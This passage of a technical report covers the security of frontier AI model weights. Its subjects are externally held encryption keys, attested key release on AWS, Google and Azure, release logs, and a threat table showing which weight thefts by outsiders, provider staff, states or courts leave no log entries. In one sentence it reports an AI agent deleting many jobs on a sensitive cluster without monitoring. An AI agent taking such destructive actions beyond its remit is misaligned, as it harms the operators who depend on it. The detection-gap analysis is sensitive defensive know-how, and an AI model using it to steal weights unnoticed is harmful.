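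$$r_i = H\big(r_{i-1} \,\|\, H(s_i)\big).$$

Changing any piece, or the order in which they run, changes the final value *r*ₙ. With nonce *N*, temporary public key *p* and data key *k*, the report and the answer are

$$R = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{chip}}(r_n \,\|\, N \,\|\, p), \qquad c = \mathrm{Enc}_{p}(k).$$

The nonce shows that the report is new. Without it, someone could present an old report, signed before the developer withdrew its approval of a faulty version. The report has to include the public key because otherwise an intruder could forward a genuine report with their own public key and receive the data key.

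Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, used a similar exchange to protect chat messages sent to a model on an NVIDIA H100, an AI chip. They found that it added negligible delay when the model was large enough, for example 32 billion parameters.

### What the log entry gains

Suppose one of the developer's 1,000 servers requests an object's data key. An ordinary log entry might contain the server's role or the code `CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS`. An attested entry also shows that the key went to a protected machine running, say, build 41 of the developer's inference software.

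| | Caller name | Reason code | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it describes | The account that made the request | The purpose of the request | The software that will receive the data key |
| Who vouches for it | AWS | Google | Whoever controls the signing hardware, ideally a chip maker independent of the provider |
| What a thief with the developer's credentials gets | An entry in the developer's name | The ordinary code for customer access | No data key, unless the thief also runs approved software |
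| Can an auditor check it later? | Only against AWS's records | Only against Google's records | Yes, with the maker's public key |

The hardware signs each report with a private key, so the developer can't forge one, although it could forge a request using AWS's shared signing secret. But the key service must keep the whole report and the nonce so that an auditor can verify them. If it logs only that the check succeeded, the auditor has to trust the developer.

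Attestation doesn't identify the person behind a request. A thief who controls the developer's cloud account could start another copy of the approved software and receive a key in the normal way. The thief could then use the model, but could copy the weights only if the software allowed it.

The measurement also helps establish *T*, the longest time that anyone keeps an exposed data key. If the developer's measured software erases the key after 100 seconds and no other software receives it, the developer has evidence that *T* is 100 seconds. The weights, however, stay in memory for as long as the model runs.

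### Avoiding the ordinary storage path

Attesting the developer's server does little good if the storage service decrypts the weights, because the key service then never communicates with the server that will use them.

The developer therefore has to encrypt the weights in its own software before upload and decrypt them inside the protected machine. The storage service then handles only encrypted objects, even during the upload.

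### Google's Ubiquitous Data Encryption

Google calls this arrangement ubiquitous data encryption. Lee and Saboori's *Trust Google Cloud more with ubiquitous data encryption* presents it as a way to protect data verifiably without limiting where customers store and process it. The developer sets up its key manager with a special endpoint, an address for one external key and its policy. The key manager and the protected machine then encrypt the data keys that pass between them, so Google's KMS can relay them but not read them.

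Thales' *Google Cloud External Key Manager Resources* describes four ways to use such an endpoint. Two of them suit a developer who wants to protect weights:

- The developer's own machines generate the data key and encrypt the checkpoint before upload, and only an attested confidential virtual machine can get the data key unwrapped.
- A confidential virtual machine in Google's cloud generates the data key, for example after training a model there, and only an attested confidential virtual machine can get it unwrapped.

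Another option lets only a confidential virtual machine wrap the data key, but lets an ordinary machine unwrap it. This shows where the data came from but doesn't protect it when someone reads it. The remaining option doesn't use attestation.

The Thales integration is no longer a preview. The documentation for version 2.6 of Thales' key manager warned against using the integration's endpoints in production, but Thales' *Release Notes* say the feature is complete as of version 2.7.0. Thales' *Integrating with Intel® Tiber™ Trust Services and Intel TDX for Confidential Computing* contains a preview warning, but that document covers a separate feature.

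The default settings offer little protection. According to Thales' *Google Cloud EKM APIs*, the key manager creates an ordinary endpoint unless the developer asks for the special type. Even the special type doesn't require a confidential virtual machine for decryption until the developer turns that requirement on. The developer can also limit the endpoint to certain projects, zones and machine names, but Thales enforces these limits only when the request comes from a confidential virtual machine. If the developer sets the limits but leaves the requirement off, an ordinary machine could bypass them.

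Thales' basic policy has no field for a software measurement. It can require a confidential virtual machine with an approved name, but someone who controls the developer's cloud account might be able to give that name to a machine running different software. Before relying on this arrangement, a developer should ask Thales whether a custom policy can check measurements.

### Google's encryption tool

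The developer can use Google's Split-Trust Encryption Tool (STET) on the protected machine. Google Cloud's *Split-Trust Encryption Tool* says STET protects data from Google's own insiders by encrypting it before upload and decrypting it only after download. STET can also present attestations to a key manager that requires them. Google publishes the code but says it is "not an officially supported Google product", which may deter a developer whose whole fleet would depend on it.

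STET can split a data key into shares and have a different key manager wrap each one, and the developer chooses how many shares decryption requires. If there are two shares and both are required, neither key manager's operator can decrypt the weights alone. If any two of three shares are enough, someone could decrypt the weights without the share that the developer's key service protects, and Premise 1 would fail. A developer who wants a complete release record should therefore make its own share required for every decryption.

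STET also helps identify the file being decrypted, which an ordinary request may not name. When used with Google's command-line storage tool, STET stores each object's upload location in the encrypted file's metadata. After decryption, it displays that location and the key's address. The developer can log both on the protected machine and check that nobody has swapped one object for another.

Google may soon offer an alternative. In *Cryptographic proof*, the description of a session at its 2026 conference, Google Cloud promised to unveil a Confidential External Key Manager that runs in a "verifiable, confidential environment". If that environment is in Google's cloud, the developer would have to rely on attestation, not physical separation, to keep the external key and the release record out of Google's reach.

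### AWS and Azure

AWS KMS checks the attestation itself. It accepts signed documents from Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated areas within a server, and from NitroTPM, which measures the software of a whole server. A key policy can require particular measurements before KMS allows the operation. KMS then encrypts the data key with the public key in the document, so only the attested machine can read the data key.

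AWS applies key policies to external key stores as it does to ordinary keys, so the developer should be able to require attestation for an external key too. But KMS would check the attestation document, and version 1 of the interface to the developer's proxy has no field for it, so the evidence would be in AWS's CloudTrail and not in the release record. KMS would also have the plaintext data key before encrypting it for the machine.

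Azure's equivalent gives the protected machine the wrapping key itself. Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* describes how a Microsoft HSM can export a key to an attested machine, based on a report from Microsoft's own attestation service. The HSM encrypts the exported key to a temporary key on that machine. The machine can then unwrap every data key that the exported key protects, so one log entry could cover all 500 objects of a checkpoint.

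This feature doesn't appear to work with Azure's external keys. The preview covers only the operations needed for data at rest, and Securosys lists no log event for an attested release.

A developer can instead build the exchange into its own key service. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a design in which the weights stay encrypted until a key service has verified the machine's hardware and software. The key service can then record the evidence itself for machines in any cloud that offers suitable hardware.

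| Arrangement | Who checks the attestation | Can the developer's key service record it? | Does it avoid the ordinary storage path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's ubiquitous data encryption, with Thales | The developer's key manager | Yes, if the key manager keeps the report | Yes |
| Attested requests to AWS's KMS, with an external key | AWS | No, the interface doesn't pass the report on | Yes, if the developer's software encrypts and decrypts the weights |
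| Azure's Secure Key Release | Microsoft | No, the key is in Microsoft's HSM | Yes, if the developer's software encrypts and decrypts the weights |
| The developer's own exchange | The developer | Yes | Yes |

### How far protection reaches accelerators

A confidential virtual machine protects the memory of the main processor, but the weights also have to reach the accelerators. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three ways to extend the protection:

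- Only the accelerator can obtain the key. The main processor passes on encrypted weights that it can't read.
- The main processor and the accelerator each have a protected area. The processor decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the accelerator.
- The accelerator has no protection of its own that the system uses, and becomes an extension of the processor's protected area.

NVIDIA's H100 accelerator has built-in support for confidential computing. A developer can check the chip through NVIDIA's attestation service, which returns a signed token that the developer can show to third parties. A key service should require this token as well as the processor's report. Otherwise, it could release a key to a machine with a protected processor but an unprotected accelerator.

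Google now offers this protection on several NVIDIA chips. In June, Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced in *Verifiable, private AI* that Confidential Space, Google's environment for approved workloads, was generally available with H100s. Confidential virtual machines with the newer RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell were in preview. Apple also uses Google's protected machines with Blackwell chips for its Private Cloud Compute service.

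The position is less clear for the providers' own accelerators. Lugani and Narjala don't mention Google's TPUs, and AWS doesn't mention its Trainium chips in the rules for attested requests. A server with Trainium chips may be able to attest to the software on its main processor, but this wouldn't show that the accelerators keep their memory secret. A developer who uses TPUs or Trainium should ask whether the accelerator can sign its own report and who can verify that report.

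When a model is too large for one chip, the connections between chips also need protection. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so holding the weights of a 2 TB checkpoint takes at least 25 of them. The chips must exchange intermediate results, and sometimes weights, over fast connections. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the security of these connections out of their analysis, so a developer needs separate evidence that they are protected.

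### What AI developers have published

Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs sets out design principles for protecting users' data and model weights, but does not announce that Anthropic runs its models this way. The paper covers inference but not training, although it suggests that the owner of a dangerous model may want to isolate the weights from the start of training, even from the owner's own staff. Attested release would help with that isolation, because the policy can refuse keys to an engineer's ordinary machine as easily as to a stranger's.

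The paper also summarises three conditions that RAND sets for confidential computing at its two highest security levels, which are meant to withstand state-backed thieves:

- The hardware includes protection against physical attacks.
- A key generated and stored inside the protected environment encrypts the weights.
- Auditors have checked the software in advance and confirmed that it doesn't leak the weights, and someone has signed it.

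An external key doesn't quite meet the condition about key storage, because the developer keeps it outside the machine that runs the model. The developer could come closer to meeting it by generating and using the key only inside an HSM that enforces the attestation policy, so that its administrators couldn't bypass the policy.

According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, the AI developer's Model Vault Encrypted product runs models in confidential virtual machines and uses Intel's attestation service to check those machines. The LessWrong post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gives about a 70% chance that OpenAI and Anthropic will both launch services of this kind by mid-2027. It argues that to steal model weights, a thief would then have to break the same protections that keep users' queries private.

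### Approved software can leak the weights

A measurement identifies software but doesn't show that it is safe. If build 41 has a flaw that lets a user read the server's memory, every server running it will pass the check, and a thief can take the weights without adding an unusual entry to the access record. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* states that its design doesn't protect against vulnerable inference code or malicious software supplied by the model's owner.

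The developer can reduce this risk by keeping the approved software small, removing remote login and blocking unnecessary network connections. But every update needs a new measurement, and a developer that updates often will be tempted to approve new versions without a careful audit.

Anyone who can edit the list of approved measurements can approve a program that copies the weights. NVIDIA excludes a compromised administrator of attestation or key release from its threat model. The developer should require two people to approve each change to the list and record the change in the same append-only log as key releases. Otherwise, one administrator could approve a malicious program, use it once and remove it from the list without leaving a record.

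### The maker of the hardware and the verifier

The key service has to trust whoever controls the keys that sign the reports. With an Intel or AMD processor, a company other than the cloud provider can control those keys. But according to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, a report can also come from a virtual security chip that Google manages. An intruder with deep access to Google's systems might be able to forge such a report, so a developer who wants evidence about Google should require a report signed by the processor.

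The service that verifies the report matters for the same reason. Google's Confidential Space can now use Intel's verification service instead of Google's, which separates the verifier from the cloud provider. If the processor is also Intel's, the verifier is still the company that made the processor.

AWS designs the Nitro hardware, signs its attestation documents and, with KMS, checks them. Its contractual service terms, as reproduced in Global Security Mag's *Delivering on the AWS Digital Sovereignty Pledge*, state that its staff have no technical means to read customers' content on Nitro servers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that a third party has verified the access controls. This is useful evidence that the system protects against a dishonest employee, but it is less useful if a state has compromised AWS or can compel it to change the system.

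### The provider has the machines

The provider's staff have physical access to the processors, while the developer usually can't inspect them. In 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the protections of current Intel and AMD processors. In some cases they obtained the keys that sign attestation reports. A thief with such a key could forge a report that approved software was running, and the key service would release the decryption key and log the release as valid.

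Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to prevent physical attacks of this kind. NVIDIA also treats physical attacks as out of scope, along with side channels, which reveal secrets through effects such as timing or power use. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, warns that users still face risks even if providers follow its guidelines.

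Current hardware alone therefore doesn't meet RAND's condition on physical attacks. Locked racks, cameras and rules that require two people to be present can help, but the provider runs them. The key service could also keep a list of the machines assigned to the developer and accept reports only from their processors. This would stop a thief from using a signing key taken from a server bought elsewhere, but not one taken from a machine on the list.

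## What the record shows when model weights are stolen

A thief can copy a checkpoint from storage or from a server that has already loaded it. The release record covers only theft from storage, and how well it covers that depends on who runs the storage.

### Three ways to host weights with a provider

Large developers use several arrangements at once. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists its main Claude models as available directly from the company and through the AWS Bedrock, Google Vertex AI and Microsoft Azure marketplaces.

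In the simplest arrangement for external keys, the developer rents servers and administers them itself. It owns the cloud account, creates the buckets and disks, and chooses the key for each. On Google Cloud, it can also choose the keys for disk snapshots and machine images.

A provider can also build and run a site for one developer, in which case control of the storage depends on the contract. An external key should work as it does elsewhere if the site uses the provider's ordinary storage services, but if the provider designs a custom storage system, the developer has to ask for external keys before construction. External keys can be available even in unusual locations. For example, Google's list of services that support them includes Google Distributed Cloud, which runs Google's systems on customers' premises.

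In a marketplace, the provider stores the weights, loads them onto its servers and sells access to its own customers. Vertex AI accepts external keys, but those keys belong to its customers and protect the customers' data. None of the three providers' documents on external keys describes a key that a model's developer could use to protect its weights in a marketplace. A developer with enough bargaining power could deliver the weights already encrypted and release the data key only to attested machines. Otherwise the provider has both the weights and the keys, and there is no record of key releases.

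| | Rented servers | Site built for the developer | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who administers the servers | The developer | The provider | The provider |
| Who controls the storage and its keys | The developer, through its cloud account | Whoever the contract names | The provider |
| Can the developer use an external key? | Yes, at Google and AWS, and in preview at Azure | Probably, if the site uses ordinary storage services | No documented way |

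A developer may know even less about weights in a government cloud. Anthropic's models for national security work run in AWS's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where users need clearances and must work from accredited networks. Anthropic wrote in February that it did not monitor how people used those models. A key service outside such a network might be unable to receive requests from it.

### Copying the files from storage

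An outsider with the developer's stolen credentials can't copy the weights without leaving entries in the record if each object has its own data key. Cloud storage decrypts an object before delivering it, so copying the 2 TB checkpoint causes at least 500 key releases. But the entries carry the developer's own account name and are easy to miss if the fleet is starting at the time.

A policy can stop this thief only by requiring something the thief lacks. One of Anthropic's security controls rejects operations on sensitive resources from outside approved network locations, even when the credentials are valid. AWS's requests to a key service sometimes include the network the call came from, so the developer could apply a similar rule to key releases.

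A provider's employee with access to its disks might copy the encrypted objects without creating an entry in the record, because copying ciphertext doesn't require a key. The copy is useless until the key service unwraps the 500 data keys, and that request would stand out. At Google, the request should carry a code for staff access, and the developer can refuse it. AWS might send only "AWS Internal", and a developer who refused every such request could interrupt ordinary maintenance.

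A thief doesn't have to unwrap the keys at the same time as copying the checkpoint. The 500 wrapped keys take up far less than a megabyte, so a thief could copy them with the checkpoint in March and try to unwrap them in September. A record with no unusual entries in March therefore doesn't show that the encrypted files are still only in the provider's buildings.

Instead of requesting key releases itself, a state that controls the provider's storage software can copy the encrypted objects and collect each data key when the developer's servers next read that object. Starting the fleet once would expose all 500 keys. The record would contain only the releases the developer expected, in the expected number.

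A court can likewise obtain the encrypted objects without an entry appearing in the record. If the developer refuses the key releases needed to decrypt them, the court might order the developer to hand over the weights. The developer would know about that order and could contest it, which is an advantage of an external key over one the provider can use alone.

### Copying the weights from a running server

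None of the four attackers needs a new key release to copy weights from memory. An outsider could log in as an engineer or exploit a flaw in the inference software. A provider's employee would need control of the physical machine or the software that manages it. A state could use either route. A court would have to order the provider to capture the contents of a live machine, which goes further than an order for stored files.

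The size of the weights helps the developer. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by IAPS, a think tank that consulted 21 experts, points out that nobody can memorise terabytes of weights and that they are harder to smuggle out unnoticed than an idea. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its sensitive environments. Copying out 2 TB takes about four and a half hours at 1 gigabit per second and more than 18 days at 10 megabits per second.

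But the provider often runs the networks that such limits apply to. IAPS lists management networks and covert channels among the ways weights could get out, and a provider's employee could also carry away a drive.

Copying also leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing afterwards. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's second risk report, describes an AI agent that deleted many jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic's automated monitoring covered neither the agent nor the employee who started it, and the company found out because the jobs were gone. Copying a checkpoint from memory would have left no such clue.

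One attack on a server does produce an entry, but the entry looks legitimate. Oliver Habryka, in a LessWrong post from November 2025, suggests that a provider's staff could redirect the setup of a new server to a different machine. Suppose the developer starts 1,000 servers and one of them is a machine that the thief has prepared. The key service releases that machine's keys as planned, and the number of entries matches what the developer expects. Only attestation by a processor that the developer recognises would give the developer a chance of noticing the substitution.

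### The eight thefts compared

The table assumes that the developer rents and administers the servers, keeps the external key outside the provider's cloud and gives each object its own data key. It also assumes that the key service doesn't require attestation.

| Attacker and theft | Does it need a release? | Does an entry appear? | Does it differ from normal traffic? | Can a key policy stop it? |
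|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider, from storage | Yes | Yes, at least 500 | Only in timing, number or network | Only with a condition that the thief can't meet |
| Outsider, from a running server | No | No | There is nothing to compare | No |
| Provider's employee, from storage | Only to decrypt the copy | Yes, on an attempt to decrypt | Yes at Google, perhaps at AWS | Yes at Google, with more difficulty at AWS |
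| Provider's employee, from a running server | No | No, or a normal one for a redirected server | No | No |
| State inside the provider, from storage | No, if it collects keys during normal reads | Only the developer's own entries | No | No |
| State inside the provider, from a running server | No | No | There is nothing to compare | No |
| Court, from storage | Only for readable weights | Yes, if the provider requests a release | Yes at Google, if the code is truthful | Yes, though the court can turn to the developer |
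| Court, from a running server | No | No | There is nothing to compare | No |

The record is therefore most useful against a provider's employee who takes files from storage and against a legal demand for readable files. It is moderately useful against an outsider. In the storage cases, it is more useful if the developer's software encrypts the weights before upload and the key service requires attestation.

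A decoy could make an outsider's theft easier to spot. Anthropic (2026) included fake model weights as bait for intruders in plans it published in October 2024. A developer could store a fake checkpoint under a separate external key. Since no server needs to load that checkpoint, a release for its key would be suspicious regardless of which account made the request or what reason was given. The developer would first have to learn which log entries come from backups and from staff listing the bucket. A thief who knew exactly which checkpoint to take would avoid the decoy.

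### Testing the table on the stolen Microsoft key

The 2023 break-in at Microsoft shows how a state's hackers can look like a legitimate user. The hackers, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and meant to retire in March 2021. Microsoft had been replacing such keys by hand but stopped after that work caused a major outage, and it had no automatic alert for old keys still in use.

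The key should have worked only for consumer email, but a flaw in how Microsoft's email service checked tokens let the group use it on business and government accounts too. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, this gave the group access to essentially any account on the service worldwide. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department's alert came from a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that compared the applications opening its mailboxes with the usual pattern. The rule had raised false alarms before, and this activity could have been normal too, but the analysts investigated anyway. The US cybersecurity agency CISA later re-enacted the theft with its own tokens. It concluded that the group could not have read the mail without leaving entries in the detailed log the State Department had paid for.

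An external key would probably not have produced a useful entry. Once the email service accepted the forged token, any request it made to a key service would have looked like one made for the mailbox's owner. If the email service already had the mailbox's key in memory, which is likely for a mailbox in daily use, it would not have needed to request it.

The record would be more useful if a similar group forged tokens for a developer's object storage. If each object had its own data key, the theft would add at least 500 entries. But the State Department's rule worked because Microsoft's log recorded which application opened each mailbox, whereas Azure's requests to an external key service seem to identify only the customer's Managed HSM. The developer would therefore have to notice the theft from the time and number of the releases.

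Unlike most of the victims in 2023, the developer would have a record of past activity. Microsoft turned on detailed logging for the Commerce Department after the break-in, but it couldn't supply earlier entries because it had never collected them for customers without the premium licence. Microsoft first reported that the group had taken Commerce's data on 21 June, but logs it provided later showed access from 6 June. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre couldn't verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity, because the British victims lacked those logs too. A developer that writes its own release record can keep it for as long as it likes.

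Still, the log that revealed Storm-0558 was the provider's, and it recorded reads of the data rather than uses of a key. A developer should therefore turn on the storage service's read log and quickly copy it out of the provider's cloud. That log can show who read which object, and checking it against the release record can show whether some entries have disappeared.

### Who counts as an insider

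The February report describes ASL-3, Anthropic's protections for its most capable models. These protections are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. They don't cover states that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with state-level resources, or "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

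Anthropic widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The August report keeps the exclusions for sophisticated insiders and states, according to ai.rud.is, and adds that no frontier developer can yet withstand such attackers. Anthropic also expects defence to get harder as it adds computing from providers with uneven security. Stronger controls on its products may also make theft more attractive by closing off other ways of getting an unrestricted model.

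Of the four attackers, Anthropic clearly aims to stop an ordinary outsider and doesn't claim to stop a state that targets it. Whether it aims to stop a provider's employee depends on what "insider" means. Habryka's post set off a public argument about this question.

Habryka argues that Anthropic was probably breaking its promise to protect its weights from corporate espionage teams. He reasons that because Anthropic sells Claude in many cloud regions, the weights must be in many ordinary data centres run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In his view, an espionage team at one of these companies could, with a senior executive's approval, get unlimited physical access to a server and read the weights from its memory.

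Habryka didn't think such a theft was likely. The estimates in the post's discussion are about a 50% chance that one of the three companies has a capable team, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year. Max Hodak, replying on Twitter, thought even this was far too high, because the theft would be a felony and Microsoft would lose much more than it could gain.

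Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies its ASL-3 protections everywhere it deploys models, including clouds, but couldn't discuss specific partners. A second reply from Anthropic argued instead that the policy already excluded this threat because it excludes sophisticated insiders. Habryka objected that this would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, when most readers would expect 50 to 100.

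The second respondent then explained that the term meant people with authorised access to the weights, and doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had such access. This definition is more natural, but it helps Habryka's case because a data centre manager who can reach the machines without authorisation is no longer an excluded insider. Anthropic's promise would therefore have to hold against that person. The respondent guessed that such a person would find it quite difficult to extract the weights, but was not confident.

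Another commenter defended the providers, citing the security company NCC Group, which found no gaps that would undermine AWS's claims about its Nitro servers. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of defeating such protections.

Both points are sound, but they concern different attackers. NCC Group's finding is reassuring about an employee who misuses AWS's ordinary tools, but less so about a team with the company's backing and time alone with the hardware. The physical attacks of 2025 make Habryka's worry more credible.

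An external key wouldn't settle the argument, because the thief Habryka describes reads the memory of a running server. For that kind of theft, the developer would need a trustworthy record of who had physically accessed each machine. Habryka doubts that Anthropic has such a record or could confirm that the provider was honest about where the machines were.

Anthropic's second respondent promised to push for clearer wording. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, recommends that developers of the most advanced models restrict even malicious insiders with the highest levels of access. It mentions employees and contractors, up to the chief executive, but doesn't specify whether a cloud provider's staff count as insiders. The policy does require a senior official to review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships. That review would be a sensible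 time to demand an external key or an attested release.

### Have developers adopted external keys?

No frontier developer appears to have disclosed that it protects its weights with externally held keys. Anthropic's February and August reports each list ten notable controls on weight security, but neither list includes external keys. The closest controls require a second employee's approval before anyone gets access to weights, and prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter.

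This is only weak evidence that Anthropic doesn't use external keys. The lists cover only notable controls, Anthropic withheld its caveats on six of the ten in August, and a developer has good reason to keep thieves from learning how it stores its keys. But a secret arrangement gives outsiders no assurance, so a regulator or customer who wants to rely on a release record would have to ask whether one exists.

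### RAND's levels and the place of the key

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels, matched to increasingly capable attackers, that Anthropic and others use. RAND warned that adequate security might soon require far more investment than developers were on course to make.

RAND's two highest security levels call for a key that stays inside the protected machine, so an externally held key can support that key but not replace it.

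Anthropic's policy recommends that the whole industry apply security roughly at RAND's fourth level to models that can automate AI research or stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting this recommendation alone.

For models that automate research, the policy also exempts companies bound by the same credible safety regime from having to treat each other as threats to their weights. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all develop AI as well as host it, so a developer could apply this exception to its cloud providers just as its models became most valuable. That would be a mistake if the regime checked only how those companies train and release models, because those checks would reveal little about who can reach a customer's servers.

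RAND's 2026 study extends the same scale to research know-how. It identifies 44 ways to attack that know-how and describes protections for five levels without prescribing any. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* turns the highest level into requirements for data centres that could plausibly withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes buildings designed for that level. They would be divided into strictly separated parts, with data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. This would make an external key harder to use, because releasing a key requires a request in one direction and an answer in the other. A diode between the servers and the developer's key service would block every release.

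The key service would then have to be inside the building, in a part that the provider's staff can't enter. A diode could still carry each log entry out to the developer as the key service wrote it, without giving anyone inside the building a way to change the copies already sent.

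## Latency and request limits

The provider has to wait for a reply from the developer's key service before it can decrypt a data key, wherever the developer runs that service. AWS, Google and Azure stop waiting after a fraction of a second, and AWS and Google also limit how many requests they send per second. For a fleet that loads its model from object storage, the request limit usually matters more than the delay per request.

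### Where the time goes

The delay of one release has four parts:

$$L = L_{\text{network}} + L_{\text{proxy}} + L_{\text{key}} + L_{\text{queue}}$$

Network latency is the round-trip time between the provider's KMS and the key service. AWS advises customers to choose a region where this is 35 ms or less. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a 35 ms round trip limits the distance to 3,500 km, and less on real routes. *AWS External Key Store (XKS)*, by Fortanix, reports ping times to Fortanix's hosted key service of 1 to 20 ms within the continental United States, about 1 ms in continental Europe and 40 to 50 ms from various Asia-Pacific countries. These times cover only the network, and they vary more over the public internet. AWS suggests that customers might use an internet connection for evaluation and a private one for production.

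The proxy takes time to check the request's signature, apply the developer's policy and write the log entry. PORTEX showed that writing the entry before releasing the key need not take long.

Decrypting a 32-byte data key takes little computation, but the request may have to travel to a separate HSM first. Thales recommends a round trip of 25 ms or less between its key manager and such an HSM. At the limit of both recommendations, network travel alone would take 60 ms.

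Queueing delay varies more than any other part of latency. Thales' *Google EKM Performance Summary* reports that a single eight-CPU server completed 90% of requests within 16 ms at 171 requests per second, and within 144 ms at 405 requests per second. The distance was the same, so nearly all of the extra time must have come from requests competing for the server.

### The current limits

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure (preview) |
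|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed for a reply | 250 ms | 150 ms | 250 ms, according to Securosys |
| Advice on distance | A round trip of 35 ms or less | As close as possible to the key's region | Close to the Azure region |
| Default limit on requests | 1,800 per second for each external key store | 100 per second for each project and region | No figure in Microsoft's announcement |

Google's time limit, 150 ms, is the strictest. According to Google Cloud's *Reference architectures for Cloud External Key Manager*, it is measured from Google's KMS in the key's location or, for a key in a multi-region location, from whichever region receives the request. A developer with servers on two continents therefore can't rely on a key service on only one of them.

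Google also has the lowest published request limit. Google Cloud's *Quotas* describes a system that took effect on 16 February 2026 and counts tokens instead of requests. Each operation with an external key uses 100 tokens, and the default allowance is 10,000 tokens per second, so the limit is still 100 operations per second. Google now lets most requests for keys inside its own KMS exceed the limit when it has spare capacity, but this doesn't apply to external keys.

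Existing projects received new limits based on their previous limits and usage, so a developer's limit may be higher. Google can also adjust a limit automatically, but it recommends increasing traffic gradually over one to two weeks to allow this. A fleet that starts all at once every few weeks doesn't increase traffic gradually, so the developer should request a higher limit in advance. Google Cloud's *Monitor and adjust Cloud KMS quotas* also suggests putting keys in separate projects so that they don't share a limit.

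It is unclear whether customers can raise AWS's limit. A table in AWS's *Request quotas* marks the 1,800 limit as not adjustable, but the introduction says that customers can adjust every request quota except the one for a different kind of key store. A developer should ask AWS before designing around either answer. Requests also count towards the account's general limit for symmetric keys, but that is much higher in some regions (100,000 per second in Northern Virginia, for example).

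The key service has to meet these limits too. Futurex's *XKS architecture*, a guide from another vendor, says AWS recommends that a proxy handle about 1,800 requests per second, and gives a maximum reply time of 250 ms.

### Why a slow reply becomes a failed read

If an external key service takes half a second to respond, the request fails because the provider's KMS has already timed out. Without the data key, the storage service can't decrypt the object, so it returns an error.

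Each request waiting for a reply from an external key manager occupies part of the storage service, and if thousands accumulate, the service may stop working for requests that don't involve the slow key. Google and Oracle both give preventing such cascading failures as a reason for limiting how long they wait. According to Oracle's *How External KMS Works*, Oracle's cloud allows one second for a reply, plus 500 ms for making the connection, and retries a request that exceeds the reply limit.

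The slowest replies therefore matter more than the average. If a fraction *p* of releases exceeds the limit, and the failures are independent, the chance that a server opens all 500 objects without an error is

$$(1-p)^{500}.$$

The chance is about 61% with *p* = 0.1% and below 1% with *p* = 1%. Retrying each failed release once raises the chance with *p* = 1% to about 95%, so the software that loads the model must be able to retry.

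AWS's *Troubleshooting external key stores* explains that AWS rates a proxy's reliability over five-minute periods. If a reliable proxy times out, KMS returns an error that triggers an automatic retry. For an unreliable proxy, KMS instead returns the same error it uses for a misconfigured key store, and the documentation doesn't guarantee an automatic retry. This limits the extra load on an overloaded proxy, but makes reads more likely to fail outright while the proxy is rated unreliable.

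Timeouts also make the release record harder to interpret. If the key service unwraps a data key but replies too late, say after 260 ms, its log contains a release even though the read failed. The retry then adds a second entry. When the network is slow, there could be enough extra entries to hide a theft unless the developer identifies these pairs. At AWS, the developer can do this by looking up the request IDs in CloudTrail.

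A request can also fail because it exceeds the provider's own rate limit. AWS throttles such requests, and Google returns a 429 error. If the provider rejects a request before contacting the key service, the release record has no entry for it.

### How many requests a key manager can handle

Thales has published two sets of measurements for its key manager with Google's service. Thales was testing its own product, but it also published the test scripts, so developers can repeat the tests on their own equipment.

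In both sets, a virtual machine in Google's central US region simulated a growing number of users who asked the key manager to wrap keys. Each run lasted 40 seconds, including five seconds to start the users and five to stop them. Thales recorded operations per second and the time within which 90% of operations finished.

The table gives the highest rate at which that time stayed below Google's limit of 150 ms. The newer results are for version 2.11 of the key manager, and the older ones come from the edition of Thales' *Google EKM Performance Summary* for version 2.8.

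| Where the key manager ran | Operations per second, version 2.8 | Operations per second, version 2.11 |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, one server with 4 CPUs | 110 | 128 |
| Google Cloud, one server with 8 CPUs | 262 | 405 |
| Google Cloud, two servers with 4 CPUs each | 187 | 313 |
| Google Cloud, two servers with 8 CPUs each | 588 | 868 |
| AWS, one server with 4 CPUs | 276 | 216 |
| AWS, one server with 8 CPUs | 559 | 576 |
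| Azure, one server with 4 CPUs | 218 | Not tested |
| Azure, one server with 8 CPUs | 545 | Not tested |
| On the customer's premises, physical appliance | 107 | Not tested |
| Private cloud, one virtual server with 4 CPUs | 250 | Not tested |

Every arrangement handled more than Google's default limit of 100 requests per second. A faster key manager would therefore make little difference to how quickly a fleet starts if the developer hasn't obtained a higher limit.

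The choice of server affected performance more than distance did. In the newer test, the eight-CPU server in AWS's Northern Virginia region took about 23 ms longer to respond than its counterpart in Google Cloud under light load, yet it handled more requests before latency reached 150 ms. This helps developers who keep the key service outside the provider's cloud to protect the record. The physical appliance performed worst, but the virtual server in a private cloud handled more than twice as many requests as the appliance, so a key manager outside the large public clouds doesn't have to be slow.

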